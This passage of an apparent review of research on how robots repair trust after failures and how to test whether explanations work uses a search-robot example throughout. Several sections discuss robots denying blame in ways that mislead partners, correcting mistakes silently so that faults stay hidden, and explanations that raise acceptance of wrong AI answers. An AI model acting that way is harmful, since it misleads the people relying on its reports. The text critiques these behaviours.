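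The last sentence of the answer is the riskiest because it is a promise. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews research on trust repair, reports that a robot can lose more trust by breaking a promise than it would have by using a simpler repair strategy. If the robot can't be sure its battery will last, it should leave out the promise and report only that the rooms are unsearched, so the partner can send someone else.

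## Explaining a failure and repairing trust after it

A robot that has failed has no decision to defend, unlike one that leaves its route to reach a survivor. Suppose the search robot marks room 4 as empty, then finds that its camera had jammed and covered only half the room. Because of that report, its partner has already sent colleagues to another part of the building. Whatever the robot does about trust, it has to withdraw the report at once because someone may be lying in the other half of the room. Most experiments don't cover this correction and instead test what a robot can say or do to regain a person's trust after a failure.

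### Six ways to respond

*A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) defines the four responses that researchers have studied most: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. In other experiments, the robot compensates the person or corrects its own mistake.

| Response | What the robot does | After the jammed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Gives the reason for the failure | "My camera jammed, so I saw only half of room 4." |
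| Apology | Expresses regret and admits fault | "I'm sorry I marked room 4 as empty." |
| Promise | States a good intention for the future | "From now on, I'll test the camera before I mark a room." |
| Denial | Rejects the blame and points elsewhere | "I searched all of room 4. Your map must be wrong." |
| Compensation | Offers something to make up for the loss | "I'll search two of your team's rooms to make up the time." |
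| Correction | Puts the mistake right | "I've freed the camera and I'm going back to room 4." |

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes how three of these might work: an apology encourages the person to forgive, an explanation informs them, and a denial misinforms them because it relies largely on inaccurate information. A promise is meant to change what the person expects the robot to do next, while compensation and correction reduce the harm.

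In practice the responses overlap. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six things an apology can contain: regret, an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. The "apology" in one experiment may be a single word, while in another it may include most of the responses in the table above. Experiments on apologies can therefore produce different results because they tested different messages.

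### The pooled evidence

Trust often partly recovers without any repair. In the fire game, players who were told only "I'm busy" had regained about half of their lost trust by the end. To find out whether an apology helps, researchers need a comparison group whose robot fails in the same way but makes no attempt to repair trust.

*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan pooled 22 studies that had such a group, with 3,763 participants in total. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the repairs had only limited success in restoring trustworthiness. Esterwood calls the overall effect real but "so small that it's not practically meaningful", and thinks the field needs a different approach.

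Psychologists commonly call an effect small if it is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If people's trust ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, an attempt to repair trust that has a small effect raises ratings by 0.2 points. Researchers can detect this difference with thousands of participants, but it is unlikely to affect whether a partner lets the robot continue or takes over the controls.

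A small average effect can hide large differences between situations. An apology might work well after a dropped box and badly after a dangerous turn, and the average would describe neither case. Esterwood and Robert's 2022 review shows how much the results vary.

| Response | Studies in which it repaired trust | Studies in which it did not | Studies in which it damaged trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
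| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Explanations look like the weakest response in this count, but the meta-analysis three years later ranked them among the best. The two results can be reconciled because the count records each study as a success or a failure, and small studies often miss small effects. Five studies could each find a slight benefit that isn't statistically significant, and pooling them could still show that the benefit exists.

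The review also suggests some reasons for the variation. In the one study that tested severity, explanations helped less after worse failures. Timing mattered in several experiments, but two of them had conflicting results on whether it matters for explanations. The one that found no effect may have been too small to detect one, since it had 18 participants and the other had 39.

### A robot that fails at puzzles

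The puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues also tested how a robot should respond to its failures. Each of the 54 people worked with TIAGo, a one-armed mobile robot, to solve six tangram puzzles, in which seven flat shapes fill a printed outline. The robot placed four shapes and the person placed three. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot froze, misplaced a shape or failed to grip one. Nothing went wrong in the other three.

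After each failure, the robot responded in one of three ways. Every participant saw all three, in varying order.

| Response | What the robot said | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| No awareness | Nothing | Carried on as if nothing had happened |
| Partial awareness | Something might have gone wrong, it apologised for any trouble, and the person should make any fixes needed | Left the mistake as it was |
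| Full awareness | It named the failure and apologised | Corrected the misplaced piece or the failed grip; after freezing, there was nothing to correct |

Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the faultless first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. Ratings of the robot's intelligence fell from 4.67 to 4.19 out of 5. After a failed grip or a misplaced piece, people trusted the robot significantly more if it had acknowledged the failure than if it had said nothing. But the full response was not significantly better than the vague one for failed grips (p = 0.15) or misplaced pieces (p = 0.49). When the robot froze, its response afterward made no significant difference.

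Each response had several parts, so it is hard to say which one helped. With full awareness, the robot said what had happened, apologized and, in two of the three failures, made a correction. With partial awareness, it made an admission, apologized and asked for help. The apology, common to both, could account for the whole benefit, but so could the sign that the robot had noticed the failure. A fairer test of explanations would keep the apology and the correction the same and change only the explanation.

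The silent robot may also have done unusually badly because the researchers had told participants before the task that it could detect some of its own mistakes. When it carried on after a mistake, it fell short of that description as well as failing at the puzzle. Its silence also meant that people didn't know what to do next. One participant was "very lost and unsure whether to help or not", and another began to think they had misread the puzzle. Acknowledging a failure is useful in such cases, even if it does nothing for trust, because it lets people know that the mistake isn't theirs.

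People reacted differently to the request for help. One participant felt more sympathetic towards the robot and was glad to help, while another thought it should have tried to fix the problem itself.

None of the differences in ratings after the robot froze was significant, so the ratings support only the conclusion that apologising for a short pause does no detectable good. They don't support Tabatabaei and colleagues' stronger suggestion that mentioning the freeze lowered trust by drawing attention to a pause people had hardly noticed. Many participants took the pause for processing time.

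The paper's abstract also reports that trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the same failure happened repeatedly than when the failures varied. But the two groups differed significantly only in perceived intelligence, and only after the second failure, not the third. The experiment doesn't provide evidence of a difference in trust, though it could have missed a moderate one because only 18 people saw the same failure three times.

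The researchers also conclude that a severe failure does extra damage to trust when it follows a mild one. Trust did depend on the severity of both failures, but the interaction between the two was not significant (p = 0.19).

The experiment measured trust once per failure, at the end of the puzzle, so it can show which response left people with more trust but not how much trust the response restored. The four questions were about whether the robot was reliable, consistent, competent and skilled, so the results don't cover benevolence or integrity.

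### How much to explain, and whom to blame

According to Tabatabaei and colleagues, LeMasurier and colleagues found that a specific explanation of a failure improved trust and perceived intelligence more than a general acknowledgement did. The puzzle experiment may have found no such advantage because its explanations told people little they didn't already know. "I made a wrong decision and placed the object in the wrong location" describes what the participant had just watched but doesn't explain the decision. The message about freezing cited unspecified "technical issues", and only the message about the failed grip gave a specific cause, that the gripper hadn't closed fully.

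The partner outside the damaged building has not seen the failure, so details matter more in the explanation. "My camera jammed" may be true, but the partner still doesn't know which of the robot's earlier reports to believe. "My camera jammed after room 2, so I saw only half of rooms 3 and 4" shows which reports are incomplete. It may lower the partner's trust in those two reports, as it should. It is also more useful than an apology to someone who needs to decide where to send a colleague.

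An explanation also assigns blame. Nagy (2023), in *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, summarises earlier experiments in which apologies worked better when the robot blamed itself than when it blamed something else. This seems to contradict Bai and Chen's finding that trust recovered best when a robot blamed an outside cause. The apology may explain the difference. If a robot apologises and then blames something else, such as the floor, it undercuts its apology, and people may hear an excuse. This problem doesn't arise when the robot only reports an outside cause, because it hasn't admitted any fault. No experiment has yet tested this account directly, and the robot should name the cause that its evidence supports, whichever kind of blame restores more trust.

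### Correcting the mistake

Talking about a mistake takes a robot little effort, whereas correcting it gives people what they originally wanted. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe two relevant studies. In one, by Lane and colleagues, robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking regained more trust than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. In the other, an online study by Lee and colleagues, people trusted a robot more if it attempted a repair, even an imperfect one, than if it stayed inactive.

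Participants in the puzzle experiment gave similar reasons for liking the full response. One was impressed that the robot had noticed its mistake and could fix it quickly. Unlike an apology, a correction is also evidence of ability, because a robot that picks up the piece it dropped has shown that it can do so.

These results come from tasks in which a bad correction does little harm. When more is at stake, people may want the robot to wait, as some of Stiber and colleagues' interviewees did. A search robot can return to room 4 without asking, because a second look only takes time. But if it has knocked a beam loose, it should wait for its partner before trying to push the beam back.

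A correction can also hide a failure. If the robot frees its camera and searches room 4 again without telling its partner, the map will be correct, but the partner won't learn that the camera jams and will trust the next report of an empty room more than they should. The robot should mention the fault even after it has corrected the result.

### When it fails again

Many experiments include only one failure, but a robot with a faulty gripper will drop more than one object. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and then offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these had fully restored its trustworthiness.

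This has at least two possible explanations. The repairs may become less effective with repetition, because a third apology for the same mistake sounds empty. Or the next failure may come before trust has had time to recover, as Webb and colleagues point out about research on repeated violations. In that case, the same words might work better if the failures were further apart.

Full recovery may also be the wrong goal. In the puzzle experiment, people gave their rating of 6.66 after a single puzzle without mistakes. The robot then failed in three of the next five. Someone who still gave it 6.66 at the end would be ignoring those failures. If calibrated trust is the aim, part of the lasting loss is an improvement, and a repair that removed all of it would leave people trusting the robot too much.

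The first failure appears to damage trust the most. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite work by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell most sharply after the first failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the second and third failures, which is compatible with that pattern. A designer who can provide only one careful explanation should probably use it for the first failure.

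### Promises

A robot's promise to do better can regain trust quickly, but it can do harm if the robot fails again. Karli and colleagues found that such a promise raised trust significantly more than a simple explanation. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues ran an online test of apologies with added warnings or promises, using a robot whose words and gestures didn't match. Tabatabaei and colleagues report that trust in that study fell further when the robot had promised to improve and then failed than when it had not responded to its failure at all.

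Whether to promise therefore depends on how likely the robot is to fail again. Let p be that probability, g the trust that a kept promise gains and l the trust that a broken one loses, both compared with making no promise. On average, a promise pays off if

p × l < (1 − p) × g

If a broken promise loses three times as much trust as a kept one gains, the promise is worth making only when the robot's chance of failing again is below 25%. At that ratio, the puzzle robot, which failed in every second puzzle, should have promised nothing. The ratio is only an illustration, because the experiments don't measure the gain (g) and the loss (l) on the same robot.

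A robot that has found and removed the cause of a failure can estimate fairly well how likely it is to fail again. If it doesn't know why its camera jammed, "I'll get it right next time" is a guess. It would be more honest and useful to say, "The camera may jam again. I'll tell you if it does."

### Playing badly and cheating

The failures discussed so far were failures of ability. Nagy explains why trust may be harder to repair after a moral failure. People know that even a competent person makes mistakes, so they can excuse one poor performance. But they tend to think an honest person would never cheat, so a single dishonest act seems to reveal the person's true character. On this account, later good behaviour does little to help, because dishonest people also behave well when it suits them.

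Nagy tested this online with a game in which people searched for gold coins with a robot that repeatedly broke their trust. The robot responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation, compensation or silence. Moral violations damaged moral trust more than poor performance did. Surprisingly, poor performance damaged trust in the robot's performance no more than cheating did, so people may also trust a robot's skills less after it cheats.

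In the published version, *A robot should compensate for its mistakes*, compensation was the most effective response. It raised trust and willingness to work with the robot again, and it made people less uncomfortable. One reason may be that compensation offers to undo the loss, and in a search for coins it is easy to see what would do so. The result is harder to apply in the damaged building, where nothing the robot offers will make up for a survivor it missed. The nearest thing to compensation there is to search the room again while the survivor could still be saved.

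Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf studied similar failures with people in the same room as a Pepper robot, which either played games badly or cheated. Unlike in Nagy's experiment, trust in the robot's performance fell more when it played badly than when it cheated. Denial caused the most discomfort after both kinds of failure. People who readily trust robots were also more receptive to its apologies, so apologies may be least effective with the people who most need convincing.

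Whether a failure seems intentional affects trust repair even when no cheating is involved. Kox and colleagues found that explaining a danger as an error restored every part of trustworthiness, while explaining it as a choice restored only the ability part.

### Denials

Denial has worked less well after moral failures. In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), 82 people played a game against a robot that broke their trust. The researchers framed the act as a failure of either competence or integrity, and the robot then apologised or denied it. People were significantly more likely to retaliate against the robot when it denied an integrity violation.

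Yet denials sometimes work. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that a denial, a promise and a justification of the mistake all helped repair trust in a game. How trust is measured also matters, because people in this study trusted a robot with a modern synthetic voice more during the game but reported trusting it less in the questionnaires.

Esterwood and Robert offer a plausible explanation for the mixed results. A denial can work only if people have some doubt about what happened, and someone who has seen the robot drop the box won't believe that it didn't. People heard about the events in audio recordings in the study where denial worked, but watched videos in the study where it failed.

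If that is right, denials work best when the partner can't check them, which is also when they are most dangerous. The partner outside the building can't see room 4 and might well believe the map is wrong. They would then distrust a good map, keep relying on a bad camera and leave half the room unsearched. A robot that isn't at fault can say so, but it should show its evidence, such as the last test image from the camera.

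### Faces, sounds and recovery over time

How a robot apologises might also matter. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks. They built a small wall from foam bricks, asking the robot to bring the ones they lacked, and in the other task they sent it to count the bricks left in a storage area. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

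People regained 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in ratings of how well the robot communicated and interacted. Ratings of its competence recovered only partly, and ratings of its autonomy changed least. This makes sense because a sad face is not evidence that the robot can count bricks. The researchers also report that younger people's trust changed more but for a shorter time, and that people in their mid-twenties showed the most lasting recovery. The evidence for these age differences is weak because the study had only 30 participants, split by age.

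*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026) found a fuller recovery of trust in a robot. Participants built block structures under the guidance of either a humanlike robot or a person who was secretly working with the researcher. In the second round, the guide made a mistake, then apologised, explained and promised to do better. Trust in the robot started lower than trust in the human and fell less after the mistake. It then returned to its starting level, while trust in the human did not.

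People's willingness to rely on the robot recovered less evenly. It seemed to return to its initial level, but the gap between robot and human widened again at the end. So a person may rate the robot as highly as before and still hesitate to depend on it.

Both experiments followed the same people from failure to recovery, which shows how trust changes but not why. Guo varied the kind of teammate and the moment of measurement, but not the repair, so there was no comparison robot that made the mistake and attempted no repair. Some of the recovery would probably have happened without one.

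### Why reviews sound more hopeful than the pooled results

In their summary of earlier work, Tabatabaei and colleagues write that an explanation combined with an apology is among the most effective ways to repair trust. They cite Kraus and colleagues, who found that explanations worked better with an apology than without. However, the meta-analysis gives little reason to expect that a robot that explains and apologises will regain most of the trust it lost.

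The two claims don't strictly contradict each other. The meta-analysis also ranks apologies and explanations highest, but the highest-ranked repairs can still have weak effects. A designer needs to know the size of the effect as well as the ranking.

Some of the optimism may come from experiments like Guo's, which don't compare the repair with a robot that stays silent after failing. In these experiments, all recovery after the repair counts as its effect, even the part due to time or to the robot working again. The meta-analysis avoids this problem because it includes only studies with a no-repair group. If trust falls by two points and would have regained one point anyway, a repair that adds 0.2 points would appear to restore 60% of the lost trust in an experiment without a no-repair group, but 10% in an experiment with one.

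The puzzle experiment shows that a robot's response to its mistakes can still make a clear difference in the right conditions. The mistakes there were visible and affected the task, silence left people confused, and the robot could often fix the problem itself. But explanation, apology and correction together were not detectably better than a vague apology with a request for help, so the experiment does not support the view that combining explanation with apology makes the difference.

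### Matching the response to the failure

A robot can respond to a failure only if it has noticed it, through its own fault checks or its partner's reaction. The table matches common failures with responses that the evidence supports or at least does not contradict. Where no trust experiment applies, the recommendation is based on what the partner needs to know.

| Failure | Suitable response | Strength of evidence |
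|---|---|---|
| A visible mistake that affects the task, such as a failed grip | Acknowledge it and correct it. If the robot can't, ask for help. | Moderate. Acknowledgement clearly beat silence in the experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, and two studies they cite favour robots that attempt a repair. |
| A short, harmless pause | Say nothing unless the pause goes on or someone asks. | Weak. No response made a detectable difference in one experiment. |
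| A mistake the partner can't see, such as the jammed camera | Report it at once, say which results it affects, and redo the work. | Strong as a matter of safety, but the trust experiments hardly cover it. |
| A failure that is likely to happen again | Warn the partner and don't promise improvement. | Moderate for avoiding promises, because of the result by Nesset and colleagues. Weak for warnings. |
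| A third or later failure | Remove the cause or give the robot less to do. Don't count on another apology. | Moderate that words alone won't restore trust fully. The alternatives are largely untested. |
| Cheating or a broken agreement | Admit it and make good the loss. Don't deny it. | Moderate. Compensation did best in one online experiment, and denial caused discomfort or retaliation in two others. |

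## Checking that an explanation worked

When the robot reports that its camera is jammed, its partner may answer "understood", but that doesn't show whether the partner knows which reports to doubt or will send someone back to room 4.

An explanation can lead a person to understand why the robot acted as it did, predict what it will do next, rely on it when they should, and say that they trust it. The repair experiments mostly measured stated trust, which can rise without the other three. For example, if the robot says, "I've checked my systems and everything is fine," its partner's trust rating might rise from 4 to 6 out of 7, even though the partner still can't say why the robot marked room 4 as empty, doesn't expect the camera to jam again, and accepts the next wrong report. Saying "My camera jams in dusty rooms" might instead lower the rating to 3 but improve the partner's understanding,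 predictions, and reliance.

### Understanding and prediction

One way to test whether people understand the robot is to show them several of its plans and ask which are sound. Chakraborti and colleagues did this with their disaster maps, but their robot never proposed an impossible route. It is better to include some plans that fail and some that waste time, and to have people name the fault, because someone can reject a bad plan for the wrong reason.

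Asking people whether they understood is less reliable. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), one version of a robot ignored people's commands while bathing them. Many still rated the task a success, and some said they had felt the robot change its force as they had asked. People did notice the failure when the robot had to scratch a particular spot.

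Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, tested prediction by showing 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asking them to choose what it would do next from six answers. When the robot gave no signal, about 14% of answers were right, no better than guessing. Expressive body movements raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. Trust ratings did not differ significantly, so people can get much better at predicting a robot with little change in how much they say they trust it.

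The text score is less impressive than it looks, because someone who reads "TURNING LEFT" only has to pick "Turn Left" from the list. A test of an explanation should use situations it didn't mention. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) had people predict simulated robots' routes on new maps, once straight after the lesson and again 24 to 36 hours later. She scored whether each predicted route matched the best one and how much worse it was by the robot's own rewards and costs. In the three-route example, predicting C and predicting A are both wrong, but C is three minutes off and A is eight. Her three teaching methods did not differ significantly, but only 30 people took the second test.

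How much people like an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them predict what a robot will do. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 29 people to predict the next move of simulated search-and-rescue agents before and after an explanation. A language model wrote some explanations from a simplified set of the agent's decision rules and others from samples of its behaviour. People found the two kinds about equally helpful, but the odds of a correct prediction were 14 times as high with the explanations based on decision rules. They also couldn't reliably spot false statements in the explanations.

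### Relying on the robot when it is right

To measure reliance, a team needs cases where the robot is wrong as well as cases where it is right. Suppose the robot reports on 20 rooms and is right about 14, and the partner accepts or overrules each report. The invented numbers below compare a reassuring explanation ("My search software is very thorough") with an informative one ("My camera jams in dusty rooms").

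| | Before any explanation | After the reassuring one | After the informative one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right report (justified reliance) | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| Overrules a right report (under-reliance) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Accepts a wrong report (over-reliance) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Overrules a wrong report (justified caution) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| All reports accepted | 11 | 18 | 13 |
| Right decisions | 13 | 14 | 17 |

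A team that counted only accepted reports would choose the reassuring explanation. The number of right decisions also rises with it, from 13 to 14, but a partner who accepted every report without thinking would also get 14 right. Over-reliance rises from two cases to five. If accepting a wrong report can leave a survivor behind, and overruling a right one only leads to a second search, the partner did better with no explanation.

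Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, offer a single number for this problem:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

In the table, false trust is 18% before any explanation, 28% after the reassuring explanation and 8% after the informative one. A partner who accepts almost nothing can also have a low false trust rate, so the rate should be read alongside the under-reliance count.

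A partner who accepts a robot's report isn't always relying on it. They may have already seen on a drone's camera that the room is empty. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people taking advice from AI systems. In 20 of them, people made their own decision first, then saw the advice and made a final decision. Researchers can then count how often people give up a wrong decision after right advice, and how often they keep a right decision after wrong advice. Only cases where the person and the robot first disagree are informative, so a team may need many more than 20 decisions. The method also doesn't suit a partner who can't see the room and would only be guessing.

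### A scout with a faulty camera

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested explanations that a robot's planning software generated automatically. Its analysis covers 140 people who each worked online with a simulated scout on three missions of eight buildings. As in the 2018 experiment with the dog-like scout, people heard the scout's verdict and decided whether to put on protective gear. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the game, and the mission restarted.

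One version of the scout was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. Each version either gave no explanation, stated its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or reported what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected. Explanations made no significant difference with the scout that was always right.

| Faulty scout | No explanation | Confidence | Observations |
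|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

People made significantly more correct decisions but did not follow significantly more recommendations, which suggests that they became better at choosing which recommendations to follow. Based on the scout's error rate of 16.7%, a rough estimate is that people without an explanation followed about 57% of the wrong recommendations and overruled 22% of the right ones. With confidence statements, the figures were about 28% and 4%. The estimate is rough because restarted missions changed the mix of buildings.

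The trust ratings, however, were almost the same for the faulty and perfect scouts when both stated their confidence, at 6.15 and 6.18. From the ratings alone, one would conclude that people had stopped noticing the fault. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty scout more because its explanations made it more useful, which is reasonable. But a single rating of the whole robot can't show whether someone knows when to doubt it.

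Self-rated understanding was also misleading. People who heard only confidence levels felt they understood how the scout made decisions, but they had not been told that the camera was at fault. Although they could work with the scout, they could not have repaired it. The researchers propose asking people to choose between body armour and chemical protection, because that choice would show which sensor they doubt.

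Confidence statements helped because the scout's working sensors sometimes conflicted with its camera, which lowered the scout's confidence when its reports were wrong. They would not help if a robot were equally confident in its correct and incorrect reports.

### Explanations that persuade too well

Later work on AI advice found less benefit. Palod and colleagues gave people difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, and of wrong ones from 54.2% to 58.0%. An explanation arguing both for and against the answer raised acceptance of right answers to 67.7% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 46.9%. Each group had only 25 people, who each saw four wrong answers, so the differences of four to seven percentage points for wrong answers could be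 due to chance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations made people follow right advice more often (74.6%, against 69.9% without them) but did not help them overrule wrong advice.

Neither experiment used robots, and a robot's partner can often check a report by looking. Still, a search robot could easily report both what it found and a reason to doubt it, such as "I saw nobody in room 4, but dust covered part of the picture."

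Doubt doesn't always stop people from following a robot. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered, and many participants who suspected a malfunction were still likely to follow its recommendation. Asking team members only whether they have doubts would not show whether they would follow the robot anyway.

### Leaving the robot alone

A person who trusts a robot can get on with other work. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) used this to measure trust. Sixty people played the video game Snake while a small tracked robot called Cozmo crossed three tabletop maps, taking about a minute on each. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as water. Half were also told in advance that the robot's program was meant to avoid those squares. Slow or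 careless play suggested that a person was busy watching the robot.

On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost the game less often. By the third map the difference had disappeared, presumably because everyone had learned what to expect. The overall pattern was significant, but the comparisons on individual maps were not. The explanation made no significant difference to how quickly people reported errors, so those who heard it didn't seem to play better by neglecting errors. Measuring reporting speed matters because someone who ignores a robot with a jammed camera also has more time for other work.

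The explanation had no overall effect on questionnaire answers, and Rosenthal and Carter conclude that questionnaires miss small changes in trust. After the robot made an error, people rated it as less reliable and trusted it less, which contradicts the statement in the paper's introduction that the errors did not affect survey answers. The game may also have measured something besides trust, because people who knew why they were watching certain squares may simply have found the job easier.

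### Trust questionnaires

Ratings are still useful for finding out what kind of trust changed. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a questionnaire of 20 short items in five groups. The reliable and competent groups concern performance, while the ethical, transparent and benevolent groups concern morals. People rate how well each word describes the robot or mark it "Does Not Fit", so they don't have to judge whether a simple machine is sincere. A ten-item version suits repeated use.

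After the jammed camera, a team might see the robot's "competent" score fall and its "transparent" score rise, which a single trust question would hide. But scores on the five groups tend to rise and fall together, and statistical analyses usually separate only performance from morals, so small differences between groups such as "ethical" and "benevolent" mean little. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) also criticizes the validation for relying on an online sample that was 76.5% white, and argues that it may not carry over to people who interact with actual robots.

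No score on such a scale says how much trust the robot deserves. *CRiDiT* (2026) defines calibration as a gap:

gap = person's trust − system's trustworthiness

A partner over-trusts the robot if their trust exceeds its reliability by more than a chosen threshold, and under-trusts it if their trust falls short by more than the same amount. Trust and reliability must be measured on the same scale, and a trust rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared directly with how often the robot is right. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes another questionnaire, in which people estimate the percentage of the time the robot was reliable. If the robot was right in 14 of 20 rooms, a partner who answers 90% overestimates its reliability by 20 percentage points. One who answers 70% has the average right but may still trust the robot in rooms where it is wrong.

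### How far the evidence reaches

Few researchers measure behaviour. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of trust in humanlike agents, counted 46 studies that relied only on what people said and seven that used objective measures such as decisions. Cohen and colleagues warn that videos may make text and speech seem more effective than they are, because a viewer at home hears no background noise and always faces the robot. The scout was also a simulation. Rosenthal and Carter used a physical robot, but it was small enough to hold and its errors had no consequences.

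Both experiments also used failures that the researchers had planned. This makes groups comparable, but real faults can include ones that the robot's designers never thought to explain. Both experiments also lasted only a single session. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that the most worrying user is one who has come to trust a robot too much after many uneventful handovers, and a single-session study can't identify that user. Field studies can be short too. In *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), 11 of 20 field studies consisted of one interaction.

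### A test a team could run

The following procedure takes about two hours per person, plus a shorter repeat. It uses a training building where nobody is in danger.

1. Write down what the explanation should change. For the jammed camera, people should doubt reports from dusty rooms and accept the others.
2. Assign people at random to two groups. One hears the explanation, and the other hears a message of the same length that gives only the robot's position and next room.
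3. Have the robot report on 20 rooms, six of them wrongly. Include at least one error that the explanation gives no reason to expect. Where people have their own view of a room, they decide first, then see the report and decide again. Every second search costs them time, and every missed dummy costs them more.
4. Give them a second job, such as keeping the radio log. Record how long they look at the robot's screen and how quickly they notice errors.
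5. In a separate run, stop the robot five times in new situations and ask what it will do next and why. Doing this during step 3 would make people watch more closely than usual.
6. Show them six plans, three of them unsound, and ask what is wrong with each bad one.
7. Finish with the ten-item trust form and ask how many of the next 20 reports they expect to be right.
8. Repeat steps 3 and 5 with different rooms the next day, after a month of ordinary use, and after any software update that changes how the robot behaves.

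The team should keep the explanation if people who receive it predict the robot's behavior better than the other group and accept no more wrong reports, even if their trust ratings fall. If their ratings rise and they also accept more wrong reports, the team should rewrite the explanation. With ten people in each group, the test can detect only large effects, so the team should not base its decision on a difference of one missed dummy.
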